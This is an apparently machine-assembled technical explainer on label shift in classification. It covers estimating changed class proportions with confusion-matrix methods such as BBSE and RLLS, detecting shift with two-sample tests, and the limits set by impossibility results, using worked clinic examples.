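# Label shift: estimating changed class proportions and adapting classifiers when the assumption holds only in part

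## What label shift is and why some assumption is needed

Label shift is a change in how common the classes are in a population, while the members of each class look the same as before. The term comes from machine learning, where a classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes such as "ill" and "healthy". A developer trains the classifier on examples labelled with their true classes, then applies it to new inputs without labels. If the illness has become more common since training, the classifier's probabilities are wrong because they still reflect the old proportions, even though ill people's symptoms haven't changed. Label shift is also called target shift, prior probability shift and, in medical imaging, prevalence shift.

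A classifier is trained on labelled data from a source distribution and deployed on a target distribution, which supplies only unlabelled data. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) aims to detect a shift between the two, estimate its size and correct the classifier. In its example, a hospital trains a pneumonia predictor in August on chest X-rays from the past year, when 0.1% of patients had pneumonia. In January, the predictor classifies 5% of a week's patients as having pneumonia. The predictor is fixed, so the patients must have changed. But 5% may not be the true rate, because the predictor makes mistakes and was trained when pneumonia was rare. Whether anyone can work out the true rate from the 5% without new diagnoses depends on what stayed the same between August and January.

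There are two common answers to that. Write x for the input, y for the class, and p_s and p_t for probabilities in the source and the target. Under label shift the class proportions p(y) change and the class-conditional distributions p(x|y), which describe what each class looks like, do not:

p_t(x, y) = p_s(x|y) · p_t(y).

Under covariate shift the inputs change in frequency, while the chance of each label given the input stays put:

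p_t(x, y) = p_t(x) · p_s(y|x).

### One set of observations, two answers

Suppose the only input is whether a patient has a cough. In the source data, 10% of patients are ill, and 80% of ill patients cough, compared with 10% of healthy patients. A simple classifier flags everyone with a cough as ill, and on the source data it produces this table.

| Share of source patients | Ill | Healthy | Total |
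|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (cough) | 8% | 9% | 17% |
| Not flagged | 2% | 81% | 83% |
| Total | 10% | 90% | 100% |

So 17% of patients have a flag, and 8 in 17 of those, or 47%, are ill. In the target population, 24% of patients have a flag, and nobody has diagnosed any patients.

Under label shift, the ill still cough 80% of the time and the healthy 10%. Since 24% of patients now cough, the share q of ill patients must satisfy 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.24, which gives q = 20%. Of every 100 patients, 24 cough and are flagged, and 16 of those are ill, so a flagged patient now has a 67% chance of being ill.

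Under covariate shift, patients with a flag still have a 47% chance of illness, and patients without one still have a 2.4% chance. Since 24% of patients have a flag and 76% do not, these rates imply that about 13% of patients are ill.

In a clinic with 1,000 patients, 200 are ill under label shift and 131 under covariate shift. A doctor who treats whenever illness is more likely than not would treat the coughing patients under label shift but not under covariate shift. Both answers fit the unlabelled data exactly. Collecting more of the same data would make the 24% more precise but would not help the doctor choose between the two answers.

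Other explanations are also possible. In a dusty autumn, for example, 10% of patients might still be ill and 80% of those might still cough, while the share of healthy people who cough has risen from 10% to about 18%. The overall rate of coughing is also 24%, but a flagged patient now has only a 33% chance of being ill. Both assumptions are false here. Without any assumption, a 24% rate of coughing is compatible with any share of ill patients from 0% to 100%. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) make the general point in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* that several assumptions may fit the same observations but imply different courses of action.

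Knowledge from outside the data can distinguish between the candidates. For instance, the covariate shift answer is true only if the cough now occurs in 86% of the ill and almost 15% of the healthy. Someone who knows the disease may have a view on whether that is likely.

The table in the example is a confusion matrix, which records how often each predicted class occurs together with each true class. Developers measure a trained model's confusion matrix on held-out source data, meaning labelled examples that they kept out of training.

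The importance weight of a class, w(y) = p_t(y)/p_s(y), is how much more common the class is in the target than in the source. Under the label shift answer, it is 2 for the ill (20% over 10%) and 0.89 for the healthy (80% over 90%). Multiplying the two columns of the table by these weights changes the top row to 16% and 8%, which add up to the 24% that the clinic saw. The same weighting works for any quantity. Under label shift, its average over the target equals its average over the source when each source example counts w(y) times (Li, Han and Ma, 2026, *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*).

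A model that outputs probabilities is calibrated if, among inputs that receive the same predicted probabilities, the classes occur with those frequencies. In the source population, a model that gives coughing patients a 47% chance of illness and everyone else 2.4% is calibrated. A model that gives the two groups 90% and 1% is miscalibrated, although at a 50% cut-off it flags the same patients as the plain coughing rule. A model calibrated on one population may be miscalibrated on another. If label shift holds, 67% of the target patients to whom the first model gives a 47% chance of illness are ill.

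A quantity is identifiable if the assumptions, together with unlimited observable data, leave only one possible value for it. Under label shift, the share of ill patients is identifiable here because the ill and the healthy cough at different rates, so each share produces a different overall rate. If 10% of both groups coughed, the overall rate would be 10% whatever the share, and even data on a million patients would not reveal the share. With more classes, Garg and colleagues require the classes' distributions of the observed data to be linearly independent, so no class's distribution can be a weighted combination of the others'. Lipton and colleagues also require every class in the target to occur in the source, since otherwise there are no source examples from which to learn its distribution.

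### Causes, effects and the choice of assumption

When data alone can't determine which assumption holds, we can sometimes choose based on the direction of cause and effect. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, call prediction causal when the input causes the label, and anticausal when the label causes the input. Reading a handwritten digit is anticausal because the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image. Diagnosis is also anticausal because diseases cause symptoms.

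Their argument relies on the principle that the mechanism that turns a cause into an effect is independent of how often the cause occurs, so a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. In causal prediction the mechanism is p(y|x), which should stay the same when the distribution of inputs changes. This is covariate shift. In anticausal prediction the mechanism is p(x|y), and the same principle leads to label shift. For example, an epidemic raises the proportion of patients who are ill without changing how often the illness causes a cough. The probability of illness given a cough must then rise, whereas under covariate shift it would stay the same.

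This argument only makes the assumption plausible, and Schölkopf and colleagues say that they prove no theorems. The principle makes it reasonable to expect p(x|y) to stay the same when only p(y) has changed, but it doesn't guarantee that only p(y) has changed. A new strain of the disease could change both p(y) and p(x|y) by making more people ill and causing less coughing.

Even the causal direction can be hard to establish, because it depends on where the labels came from. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether digitally editing the image beforehand would have changed the label. If photographs of skin lesions are labelled by biopsy, editing a photograph would not change its label, so the task is anticausal and label shift may hold. If a dermatologist labels the same photographs by eye as "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant",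 editing could change the label, so the task is causal. The direction is even harder to determine when labels come from radiology reports, since the radiologist may have relied on blood tests as well as the scan.

Castro and colleagues also list ways in which p(x|y) can change in an anticausal task. A disease may produce different signs in a new population, which they call manifestation shift and consider impossible to correct without strong assumptions about the nature of the difference. A hospital may also use a different scanner. Label shift, by contrast, can arise without any change in the world, when a developer selects training cases by diagnosis or balances the classes to make training easier.

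### The impossibility theorems

Richer data than the cough example's two possible inputs, and a cleverer algorithm, do not always make the choice of assumption matter less. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves this for some popular assumptions. (Domain adaptation means learning from a source in order to predict well on a target.) The paper considers a learner with labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and three conditions that might help it: covariate shift; similar inputs in source and target, by a particular measure of distance; and a shared good classifier, meaning that a single classifier in the family under consideration has low error on both.

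Assuming covariate shift and similar source and target inputs does not guarantee success, and neither does assuming covariate shift and a single classifier that does well on both source and target. In each case, there are source and target input distributions such that, for any learning algorithm and sample size, some labelling of the target satisfies the assumptions but gives the algorithm at least a 50% chance of misclassifying at least half the target. Earlier work shows that similar inputs and a shared good classifier are sufficient together, and adding covariate shift to them gives no further benefit.

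The proof constructs two targets that no learner can tell apart. Many points lie close together on a line, numbered in order. The source consists of the odd-numbered points, all in class 0, and the target consists of the even-numbered points, without labels. The source and target inputs therefore look almost alike. The even-numbered points could all be in class 0 or all in class 1. Covariate shift holds either way, because the source and target have no points in common, so their labels cannot conflict. Any classifier's error rates on the two possible targets add up to 1, so it is wrong at least half the time on one of them.

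They also examined the common remedy of reweighting source examples so that their inputs resemble the target's. They constructed pairs of tasks that look the same to the learner. In one task, reweighting lowers the target error from 1 towards 0, and in the other it does the reverse.

Covariate shift gave a definite answer in the clinic because there were only two inputs, cough and no cough, and each occurred many times in the source. With X-rays, hardly any image recurs, so assuming that identical images have the same chance of illness tells us almost nothing unless a further assumption relates different images. In a follow-up, *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner (2012) found that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, though in some settings most of those examples can be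 unlabelled and come from the target.

Label shift is a much tighter constraint than the ones the theorems consider. With k classes, it leaves only k − 1 unknown numbers, the class proportions, however complicated the inputs are. If those numbers are identifiable, the whole target distribution is fixed. This makes the problem tractable, but it also makes the result depend heavily on the assumption being true. In the dusty autumn, the same calculation would still have returned 20% ill, and the clinic could not have told from the 24% that the assumption had failed.

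### From screening tests to deployed models

Epidemiologists got here first, because a screening test is a classifier with known error rates. Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that their estimator had an antecedent in Buck and Gart (1966), in *Comparison of a Screening Test and a Reference Test in Epidemiologic Studies*. Twelve years after that, Rogan and Gladen showed in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of the share of ill people, and gave the adjustments. (In the source clinic above, 17% test positive and 10% are ill.)

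In machine learning, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, addressed classifiers whose training data have the wrong class proportions, as happens in case-control studies, where researchers recruit patients because they have the disease. They gave an iterative procedure that adjusts the classifier's outputs without changing the model. Saerens and Decaestecker later recalled, in *The old EM algorithm for quantification learning* (2022), that their own problem had been classifying land cover from remote sensing images. George Forman made estimating class proportions a task in its own right. He named it "quantification" in 2005, according to *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), and his 2008 article *Quantifying Counts and Costs via Classification* is the usual reference. One of his methods, Adjusted Count,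 corrects the raw count of positive predictions using the classifier's true and false positive rates, much as the epidemiologists had done.

The basic arithmetic was about fifty years old when Lipton and his co-authors at Carnegie Mellon University published their paper in 2018. They added guarantees for the modern setting, in which an input is an image with thousands of pixels and the classifier is a neural network that nobody fully understands. Their method, Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE), uses only the classifier's outputs. They proved that its estimates converge on the true proportions even if the classifier is biased or uncalibrated, so long as its confusion matrix is invertible, and they bounded the error for finite samples. Two years later Garg and colleagues, also at Carnegie Mellon, found conditions, including calibration, under which the procedure of Saerens and his co-authors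 also converges. Later papers from the group loosened the assumption itself to allow a new class in the target (open-set label shift) or limited changes in what the classes look like (relaxed label shift). Li and colleagues report that the confusion matrix approach is still the most widely adopted.

*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) surveys two kinds of link between the fields: either methods for a type of shift also serve a safety goal, or the shift and the safety problem are defined so similarly that methods for each can be used on the other. It connects open-set label shift with uncertainty quantification, since a model should be uncertain when given an example from an unfamiliar class. It connects inner alignment, the question of whether a trained system pursues the objective its developers trained it on, with spurious correlations rather than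 label shift. Its other link for label shift is to fairness. If a model relies on features that look the same within each class across groups of people, its predictions satisfy equalized odds, a criterion that requires equal error rates in every group. This follows from the definitions, but it doesn't ensure that a positive prediction is equally reliable in every group. Suppose the source and target clinics serve two different groups, with label shift between them. The cough flags 80% of the ill and 10% of the healthy in both groups, so equalized odds holds, but a flagged patient has a 47% chance of being ill in one group and 67% in the other.

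## Detecting a shift and testing whether label shift explains it

Before estimating new class proportions, a developer should check that something has changed. Without target labels, the developer can only compare inputs, and a statistical test on images with thousands of pixels may need an enormous sample to tell two distributions apart. Lipton and colleagues proposed testing the classifier's outputs instead, a method they call black-box shift detection. The developer runs the same classifier on held-out source data and on target data, then applies a two-sample test, which calculates how likely a difference at least this large between the two sets of outputs would be if nothing had changed.

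In the clinic, the classifier flagged 17% of source patients and 24% of target patients. If the true flag rate were still 17%, the share flagged among 1,000 target patients would typically be off by about 1.2 percentage points (the standard error, √(0.17 × 0.83 / 1000)). The 7-point gap is almost six standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. This calculation treats the 17% as exact. If it came from only 1,000 held-out patients, the gap would be about four standard errors. With 100 target patients, the gap would be less than two standard errors, and a test at the usual 5% significance level would not detect the change.

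### What a change in the outputs implies

Under label shift, if the confusion matrix is invertible and the source contains every target class, the distribution of predicted classes changes if and only if the class proportions change. Let C be the confusion matrix, w the list of importance weights, and 1 a list of ones. The shares of predicted classes are C·w in the target and C·1 in the source. If these are equal, then C·(w − 1) = 0, and because C is invertible, every weight must be 1. In the clinic, if a share q of patients is ill, the flag rate is 0.1 + 0.7q, which equals 17% only when q is 10%.

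Without label shift, a change in the classifier's outputs still means that the inputs have changed, because the classifier is fixed. The test can therefore detect many other kinds of shift. But unchanged outputs no longer rule out a shift. If the share of ill patients fell to 5% while coughing among the healthy rose to about 14%, the clinic would still flag 17% of patients.

Tests for label shift predate the black-box version. According to *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020), Saerens and his co-authors proposed one in 2002 that compares how likely the data are under the old and new class proportions. The black-box version is attractive because it works with any classifier and any two-sample test.

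### How well detection works

Lipton and colleagues tried their method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They split 60,000 images equally into training, validation and test sets, and removed a fraction of the 5s from the first two. They trained a small neural network and compared its outputs on the validation and test images. When they removed no 5s, their test raised false alarms at the rate they had chosen. When they removed half the 5s, it detected the shift more often than a leading kernel test, which compares the images themselves by measuring the similarity between pairs. It did nearly as well as a test that used the true labels, which would be unavailable in practice.

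Detection improved with the quality of the classifier. When 80% of the 5s were missing, a network trained for five passes over the data detected the shift much more often than one trained for a single pass. The smallest singular value of its confusion matrix was also larger, which means the matrix was further from being non-invertible. Developers can calculate this value from labelled source data and use it to compare candidate classifiers before deployment.

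These experiments satisfied the label shift assumption by design, but Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) deliberately broke it in *Failing Loudly*. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. They added noise to the target images; rotated, moved or zoomed them; made small adversarial changes meant to fool a classifier; removed images of one class; or combined some of these. Each change affected 10%, 50% or all of the relevant images, and target samples ranged from 10 to 10,000 images. The table gives the share of all these shifts that each of several tests detected at a 5% significance level.

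| What the test compares | 100 target images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Output of a classifier trained to tell source from target | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Classifier's predicted classes only | 22% | 46% | 57% |

The figures for the probabilities and the pixels come from testing each dimension separately and correcting for the number of tests. Rabanser and colleagues also ran kernel tests, which compare all dimensions together, but on at most 1,000 images because these tests require a lot of computation. The kernel tests detected 61% at best. So the classifier's probabilities worked well even where the theorem doesn't apply, and reducing them to a single predicted class lost a lot of information.

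Pure label shift was among the hardest cases to detect. When the only change was that some images of one class were removed, the test on probabilities detected it 7% of the time with 100 images, 40% with 1,000 and 70% with 10,000. The theorem guarantees that the outputs change, but the change can be tiny. Removing a tenth of one class out of ten lowers its share from 10% to 9.1%. With 1,000 images, that drop is about one standard error of the estimated share, even when the true labels are known. At the other extreme, when the target consisted entirely of zeros, some of them also distorted, 20 images were always enough to detect the shift.

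*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) reproduced some of the tests from *Failing Loudly*, but not those on classifier outputs. With 1,000 images, its kernel test detected 60% of the class removals on MNIST and 27% on CIFAR-10. Their average is about the same as the 40% for classifier probabilities, so the advantage over kernel tests that Lipton and colleagues found may not be general. Each of these rates comes from only 15 to 30 runs.

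### What later comparisons changed

Tests on a classifier's outputs can miss shifts in medical images, even when nobody is trying to hide them. Rabanser and colleagues had guessed that this would be very rare, though they acknowledged that it is easy to construct a shift that leaves the outputs unchanged. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) varied the share of female patients in sets of chest X-rays. Tests on the outputs of a pneumonia classifier detected fewer than 5% of these changes, which is no better than the false alarm rate. In mammography, with 250 target exams, output tests detected 25% of changes in the mix of scanners, while tests on features from trained image networks detected at least 80%.

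For changes in disease prevalence, the ranking was reversed, with output tests doing best and feature tests detecting less than half of the changes on average. This makes sense, because a classifier trained to recognise pneumonia must retain information about pneumonia but can discard information about the scanner. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore combined the two kinds of test, and with 1,000 images the combination detected nearly every kind of shift more than 80% of the time.

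Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, found that a different method, a classifier trained to tell source from target images, did best overall on 130,486 retinal images. With 500 images for training and 500 for testing, it always detected a switch to lower-quality images or to patients with other eye diseases. It was also the only method to detect a switch to female patients alone, but it needed 30,000 training images to do so 79% of the time. Output tests need no training data from the target, which is an advantage soon after deployment. Koch and colleagues did not simulate a change in disease prevalence alone, so we can learn little about label shift from their ranking.

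A detected shift may also be harmless. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, compared 16 detection methods on 14 datasets, using models that classify table rows from labelled examples included in the input. Tests on the models' probabilities detected between 61% and 100% of the seven shifts that clearly lowered accuracy. They also raised alarms at least 24% of the time on each of the other seven, and every time on one where accuracy had improved. The data really had changed, so these alarms weren't statistical errors. Nguyen and colleagues' own detector was better at balancing detection of harmful shifts against alarms on harmless ones, but it too nearly always raised alarms on some harmless shifts, and they place pure label shift outside its scope.

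In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser and colleagues detected a shift between MNIST's official training and test images, even though the split is supposedly random. They found that the 6s in the training set lean slightly further to the right. The shift didn't harm the classifier, but label shift would have been the wrong explanation for it because what changed was the appearance of a class.

### Can unlabelled data refute label shift?

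*Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) points out that if the distribution of inputs within each class is fixed, any change in the inputs must come from the class proportions. Detecting a change can't establish that the within-class distributions are fixed. Whether the data can provide evidence against that assumption depends on how much information the classifier outputs.

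When a classifier outputs only one of k classes, the target data supply k shares of predicted classes. These shares add up to 1, so they give k − 1 independent equations for the k − 1 unknown class proportions. If the confusion matrix is invertible, these equations always have exactly one solution. Label shift therefore fits the predicted classes perfectly whether or not it is true, as it did in the dusty autumn, when the clinic calculated that 20% were ill and the true figure was 10%.

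The exception is a solution with negative proportions. Under label shift, the clinic's flag rate must lie between 10%, if nobody is ill, and 80%, if everybody is. A flag rate of 8% would imply that −3% of patients are ill. Chance could still explain that rate among 1,000 patients, because we would expect 100 flags if all of them were healthy, and 80 is only about two standard errors lower. Among 10,000 patients, 8% would be almost seven standard errors too low.

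Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero before retraining a classifier. This is reasonable when a class is rare and its estimate is noisy, but a developer who does it automatically may discard the only evidence against label shift that the predicted classes can provide. *Exact fit of simple finite mixture models* (2014) instead suggests a procedure that raises an alarm when no solution has all its proportions positive. According to the paper, the alarm may mean that the model includes too many classes, which is a less serious problem than a failure of label shift.

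More detailed outputs allow a stricter test. Suppose the clinic also records whether a cough is mild or severe, and the dust causes only mild coughs.

| Share of patients | Severe cough | Mild cough | No cough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, in the source | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Healthy, in the source | 2% | 8% | 90% |
| Target under label shift, 20% ill | 11.6% | 12.4% | 76% |
| Target in the dusty autumn, 10% ill | 6.8% | 17.2% | 76% |

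There are now two free numbers and only one unknown. In the dusty autumn, the severe coughs imply that 10% of patients are ill, while the mild coughs imply 42%. No single share fits both, so label shift is false. In general, with k classes, m distinct outputs give m − 1 equations for k − 1 unknowns, which leaves m − k surplus equations that can fail. A classifier that outputs probabilities has a practically unlimited number of distinct outputs, so it provides many surplus equations if the test uses the whole distribution of those outputs. The average probabilities alone are k numbers that add up to 1, which leaves no surplus.

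### The kernel residual test

Under label shift, the target inputs are a mixture of the source's class-conditional distributions in new proportions, as *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) describes. One can therefore estimate the proportions, build the mixture they imply and check whether it matches the target. Lipton and colleagues describe such a test in an appendix. They weight each source example by the estimated weight of its class and measure the remaining difference, or residual, from the target:

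‖ (1/n) Σᵢ ŵ(yᵢ) k(φ(xᵢ), ·) − (1/m) Σⱼ k(φ(x′ⱼ), ·) ‖²

Here the xᵢ are n source inputs with labels yᵢ, the x′ⱼ are m target inputs, and ŵ is the estimated weight. The function φ can compress the inputs, and the kernel k measures how similar two of them are. Averaging the kernel over a sample gives a profile of its distribution. With a suitable kernel, two distributions have the same profile only if they are identical, but the test cannot detect differences that φ removes. If label shift holds, the residual should be about as large as expected from sampling error and the error in ŵ.

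For the clinic, the simplest kernel is 1 when two patients have the same kind of cough or both have none, and 0 otherwise. The residual is then the sum of the squared differences between the last two rows of the table, or 0.0046. With 1,000 target patients and a large source sample, chance would typically produce a residual of about 0.0001, so the test would reject label shift.

Lipton and colleagues report no experiments with this test, but Roschewitz and colleagues evaluated a similar method. After detecting a shift, they estimate the new prevalence, resample the source images to match it, and test again. If the image features no longer differ, they attribute the shift to prevalence. If the features still differ, they conclude that the images themselves have changed, and use the classifier's outputs to decide whether prevalence changed too. With 1,000 target images, the method correctly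 identified 95% of pure prevalence shifts and 85% of mixed ones.

The test's result depends partly on sample size. With a small sample, the test may be too weak to find a significant residual, and with a very large one, it may reject label shift over something as trivial as a slant in handwritten 6s. Lipton and colleagues therefore treat the test as a check on whether label shift is a good approximation.

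### Why passing every test is not proof

Suppose that 10% of patients are still ill, but a harmless virus has given one in nine healthy patients the same symptoms as the illness, in the same proportions. These patients make up another 10% of the total. Whatever the clinic records, the target inputs then have the same distribution as they would under label shift with 20% of patients ill. No test on unlabelled data can distinguish the two situations, however large the sample. The changes of scanner and patient sex that Roschewitz and colleagues tested were easier to identify because they did not make one class look like another.

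Covariate shift also fits the data, as it did when the clinic recorded only whether patients coughed. It puts no limit on how often each input occurs, so unlabelled data cannot refute it if every target input also occurs in the source. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) concludes that, given the same labelled source data and target inputs, a method that correctly estimates a classifier's error under covariate shift gets it wrong under label shift, and vice versa.

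Diagnoses could show which explanation is right in the clinic, since 67% of coughing patients would be ill under label shift but only 33% if the virus were responsible. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) develops such a test, which checks a proposed correction against labelled target outcomes as they arrive.

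## Estimating the new class proportions from a confusion matrix

The clinic used the rates at which ill and healthy people cough to work out that 20% of its patients were ill. Lipton and colleagues' method, BBSE, extends this calculation to any number of classes and any fixed classifier. BBSE is the same estimator as Adjusted Count, according to *Quantification via Gaussian Latent Space Representations* (2025).

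### From predicted classes to true classes

The classifier sees only the input x, so the true class y can affect the predicted class ŷ only by way of x. If each class still produces the same distribution of inputs, it also produces the same distribution of predictions, so p_t(ŷ|y) = p_s(ŷ|y). The share of target inputs that the classifier puts in class i is therefore a sum over the true classes j:

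p_t(ŷ = i) = Σⱼ p_s(ŷ = i | y = j) · p_t(y = j).

The developer measures the left-hand side on unlabelled target data and the rates p_s(ŷ|y) on held-out source data. Only the target proportions p_t(y) are unknown. Each of them equals p_s(y) · w(y), so we can also write

p_t(ŷ = i) = Σⱼ p_s(ŷ = i, y = j) · w(j).

The first factor in the sum is now the entry in row i and column j of the confusion matrix C. If μ is the list of predicted shares in the target, the k equations together are μ = C·w, and inverting C gives the weights, w = C⁻¹·μ.

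In the clinic, 76% of target patients have no flag and 24% have one, so the two equations are

0.81 · w(healthy) + 0.02 · w(ill) = 0.76

0.09 · w(healthy) + 0.08 · w(ill) = 0.24.

Subtracting the first equation from nine times the second gives 0.70 · w(ill) = 1.40, so w(ill) = 2. The first equation then gives w(healthy) = 0.72/0.81 ≈ 0.89. Multiplying these weights by the source proportions, 10% ill and 90% healthy, gives new proportions of 20% ill and 80% healthy.

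The inverse matrix gives the same result in one step, and also shows how errors grow:

| C⁻¹ | Share not flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| w(healthy) | 1.27 | −0.32 |
| w(ill) | −1.43 | 12.86 |

The second row gives w(ill) = −1.43 × 0.76 + 12.86 × 0.24 = 2. If chance raised the flag rate from 24% to 25%, the weight would rise to 2.14 and the estimated share of ill patients to 21.4%. In a sample of 1,000 target patients, the flag rate has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, which adds a standard error of 1.9 points to the estimated share. If the confusion matrix comes from 1,000 held-out patients, of whom only 100 are ill, the standard error of the share grows to about 2.5 points. The clinic could therefore report 20%, give or take 5 points.

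BBSE relies on the same three assumptions as black-box detection: label shift, a source that contains every target class, and an invertible confusion matrix. A developer can check on source data whether the matrix is invertible. Label shift is a stronger assumption than necessary, because the derivation only requires p(ŷ|y) to stay the same. Ziegler and Czyż (2023), in *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators*, point out that this may be true even when p(x|y) has changed. For example, BBSE still works if the backgrounds of photographs change but don't affect the classifier's predictions. It fails in the dusty autumn because the extra coughs do affect the predictions.

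### The error bound

Under these assumptions, Lipton and colleagues bound the error in the estimated weights ŵ for n held-out source examples and m target examples. If n is greater than 80 · log n / σ², then with probability at least 1 − 3k/n¹⁰ − 2k/m¹⁰,

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (c/σ²) · ( ‖w‖² · log n / n + k · log m / m ).

Here c is a constant, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and σ is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix. The first term in the brackets comes from measuring the confusion matrix, and the second from measuring the predicted shares. Ignoring the logarithms, four times as much labelled and unlabelled data halves the error. More unlabelled data reduces only the second term, so it can't make up for a badly measured confusion matrix.

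The size of the weights matters because the equations multiply each column of the matrix by the weight of its class. A class that was rare in the source and is now common has a large weight, and its column comes from few examples, so errors in that column affect the estimates more.

The smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, σ, measures how well the predictor separates the classes. If the weights change by some distance, the predicted shares change by at least σ times that distance. When σ is small, two quite different sets of class proportions can produce almost the same predicted shares, and a little sampling noise can make them indistinguishable. When σ is zero, some changes in the proportions don't affect the predicted shares. σ is highest for a perfect classifier, where it equals the share of the rarest class in the source.

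Accuracy is a poor guide to σ, as four possible classifiers for the clinic show:

| Classifier | Accuracy in the source | Share of the ill flagged | Share of the healthy flagged | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everyone with a cough | 89% | 80% | 10% | 0.077 |
| Flags everyone without a cough | 11% | 20% | 90% | 0.077 |
| Weak test | 59% | 50% | 40% | 0.014 |
| Flags nobody | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

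The second classifier is almost always wrong, but it contains the same information as the first. It flags 76% of target patients, and correcting this rate with its own confusion matrix gives an estimate of 20% ill. BBSE can correct any bias measurable in the source, as long as the bias stays the same in the target. The fourth classifier is the most accurate, but it is useless for this estimate because it flags 0% of patients however many are ill. The weak test works in principle, but a one-point error in its flag rate becomes a ten-point error in the estimated share of ill patients. According to the bound, it needs about 30 times as many patients as the cough rule for the same precision.

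The bound is more useful for seeing what drives the error than for estimating its size. For the cough rule, it applies only with more than about 160,000 held-out patients. Even with 200,000 patients in each sample, the constants in the proof allow an error of 2.4 in the weights, when the larger true weight is 2. The direct calculation above, with just 1,000 patients in each sample, gave a standard error of 2.5 points in the share of ill patients, or about 0.25 in their weight. Li and colleagues derive much tighter confidence regions.

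### Choices in practice

Lipton and colleagues train the classifier on half the labelled data and measure the confusion matrix on the other half. A network usually makes fewer mistakes on examples it was trained on, so a matrix measured on those would understate its errors on the target data. They suggest that using the same data for both steps may be worthwhile in practice when labelled data are plentiful, though this introduces a small bias that they do not know how to quantify. A company that already has a model in service can use all its new labelled data for the matrix.

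Another choice is between hard outputs, where the classifier predicts one class, and soft outputs, where it gives a probability for each. The soft version replaces counts with average probabilities, both in the matrix and for the target data. The soft matrix can be invertible when the hard one is not. If a disease is so rare that the classifier never predicts it, its row in the hard matrix is all zeros, but the average probability of the disease may still be higher among people who have it. Both versions still reduce the outputs to k averages, and Garg and colleagues attribute the advantage of maximum likelihood (MLLS) to its use of the detail lost in this averaging.

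If the matrix is still not invertible, the developer can merge classes that the classifier confuses. BBSE then estimates the merged classes' combined share and the shares of the other classes, but not the share of each merged class. Lipton and colleagues also suggest replacing the inverse with a pseudo-inverse, which exists for every matrix.

Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero because retraining with a negative weight would reward the classifier for getting that class wrong. The remaining proportions then add up to more than 1. At the clinic's 8% flag rate, setting the negative share of ill patients to zero leaves an estimate of 103% healthy. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) lists two remedies: rescaling the estimates after negative values are set to zero, or replacing the inversion with an optimisation that allows only valid proportions.

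Lipton and colleagues use σ both to compare candidate classifiers and as a safeguard. If σ is below a chosen threshold, their algorithm sets all the weights to 1, which leaves the classifier unchanged. A developer who can choose which examples to label should collect equal numbers from every class, since the target proportions are unknown and any class may become common. With 500 ill and 500 healthy patients instead of 100 and 900, σ for the cough rule rises from 0.077 to 0.35. This would hardly change the precision of the clinic's estimate if 20% of the target patients were ill, but if half were ill, the standard error due to the held-out data would fall from 2.9 to 1.6 points.

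### Regularised estimation

With few examples, the measured matrix can be nearly non-invertible by chance even if the true one is not, and its inverse can then produce absurd weights. Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, propose a more cautious estimator called RLLS. It estimates the change in the weights, θ = w − 1, and penalises large changes. If b is the difference between the predicted shares in the target and in the source, then C·θ = b, and RLLS finds the θ that minimises

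‖C·θ − b‖ + Δ · ‖θ‖.

The first term measures how badly θ fits the predictions, and the second pulls θ towards zero, which means no shift. In theory, Δ should be an upper bound on the error in the measured confusion matrix. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues found that 1% of that bound worked better in their experiments, so in practice Δ is a setting to tune.

The final weights are 1 + λθ, where λ ranges from 0 to 1 according to how far we trust the estimate. A simple rule, which ignores logarithmic factors, sets λ to 1 when there are enough target examples and to 0 otherwise. For the clinic, with 1,000 labelled patients and a largest expected shift of ‖θ‖ = 1, the rule sets λ to 1 once there are about 480 unlabelled patients.

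RLLS reduces noise but adds some bias. If the shift is large, the penalty makes the estimated shift too small. The error bound for RLLS doesn't require a minimum sample size, and in the squared error, the term for the target sample no longer grows in proportion to the number of classes. The error still depends on 1/σ, because a penalty can't restore information that the predictor doesn't provide.

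The penalty has no effect when Δ is smaller than σ. Moving θ a distance d away from the exact solution worsens the fit by at least σd and reduces the penalty by at most Δd, so the exact solution remains the best. Once Δ exceeds σ, the estimate can change abruptly. In the clinic, the weight of the ill is still 2 when Δ is 0.07, but falls to 1.08 when Δ is 0.1. With equally common classes, σ is at most 0.1 for ten classes and 0.01 for 100, so the same penalty is far more likely to change the estimate when there are 100.

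### Experiments with simulated shifts

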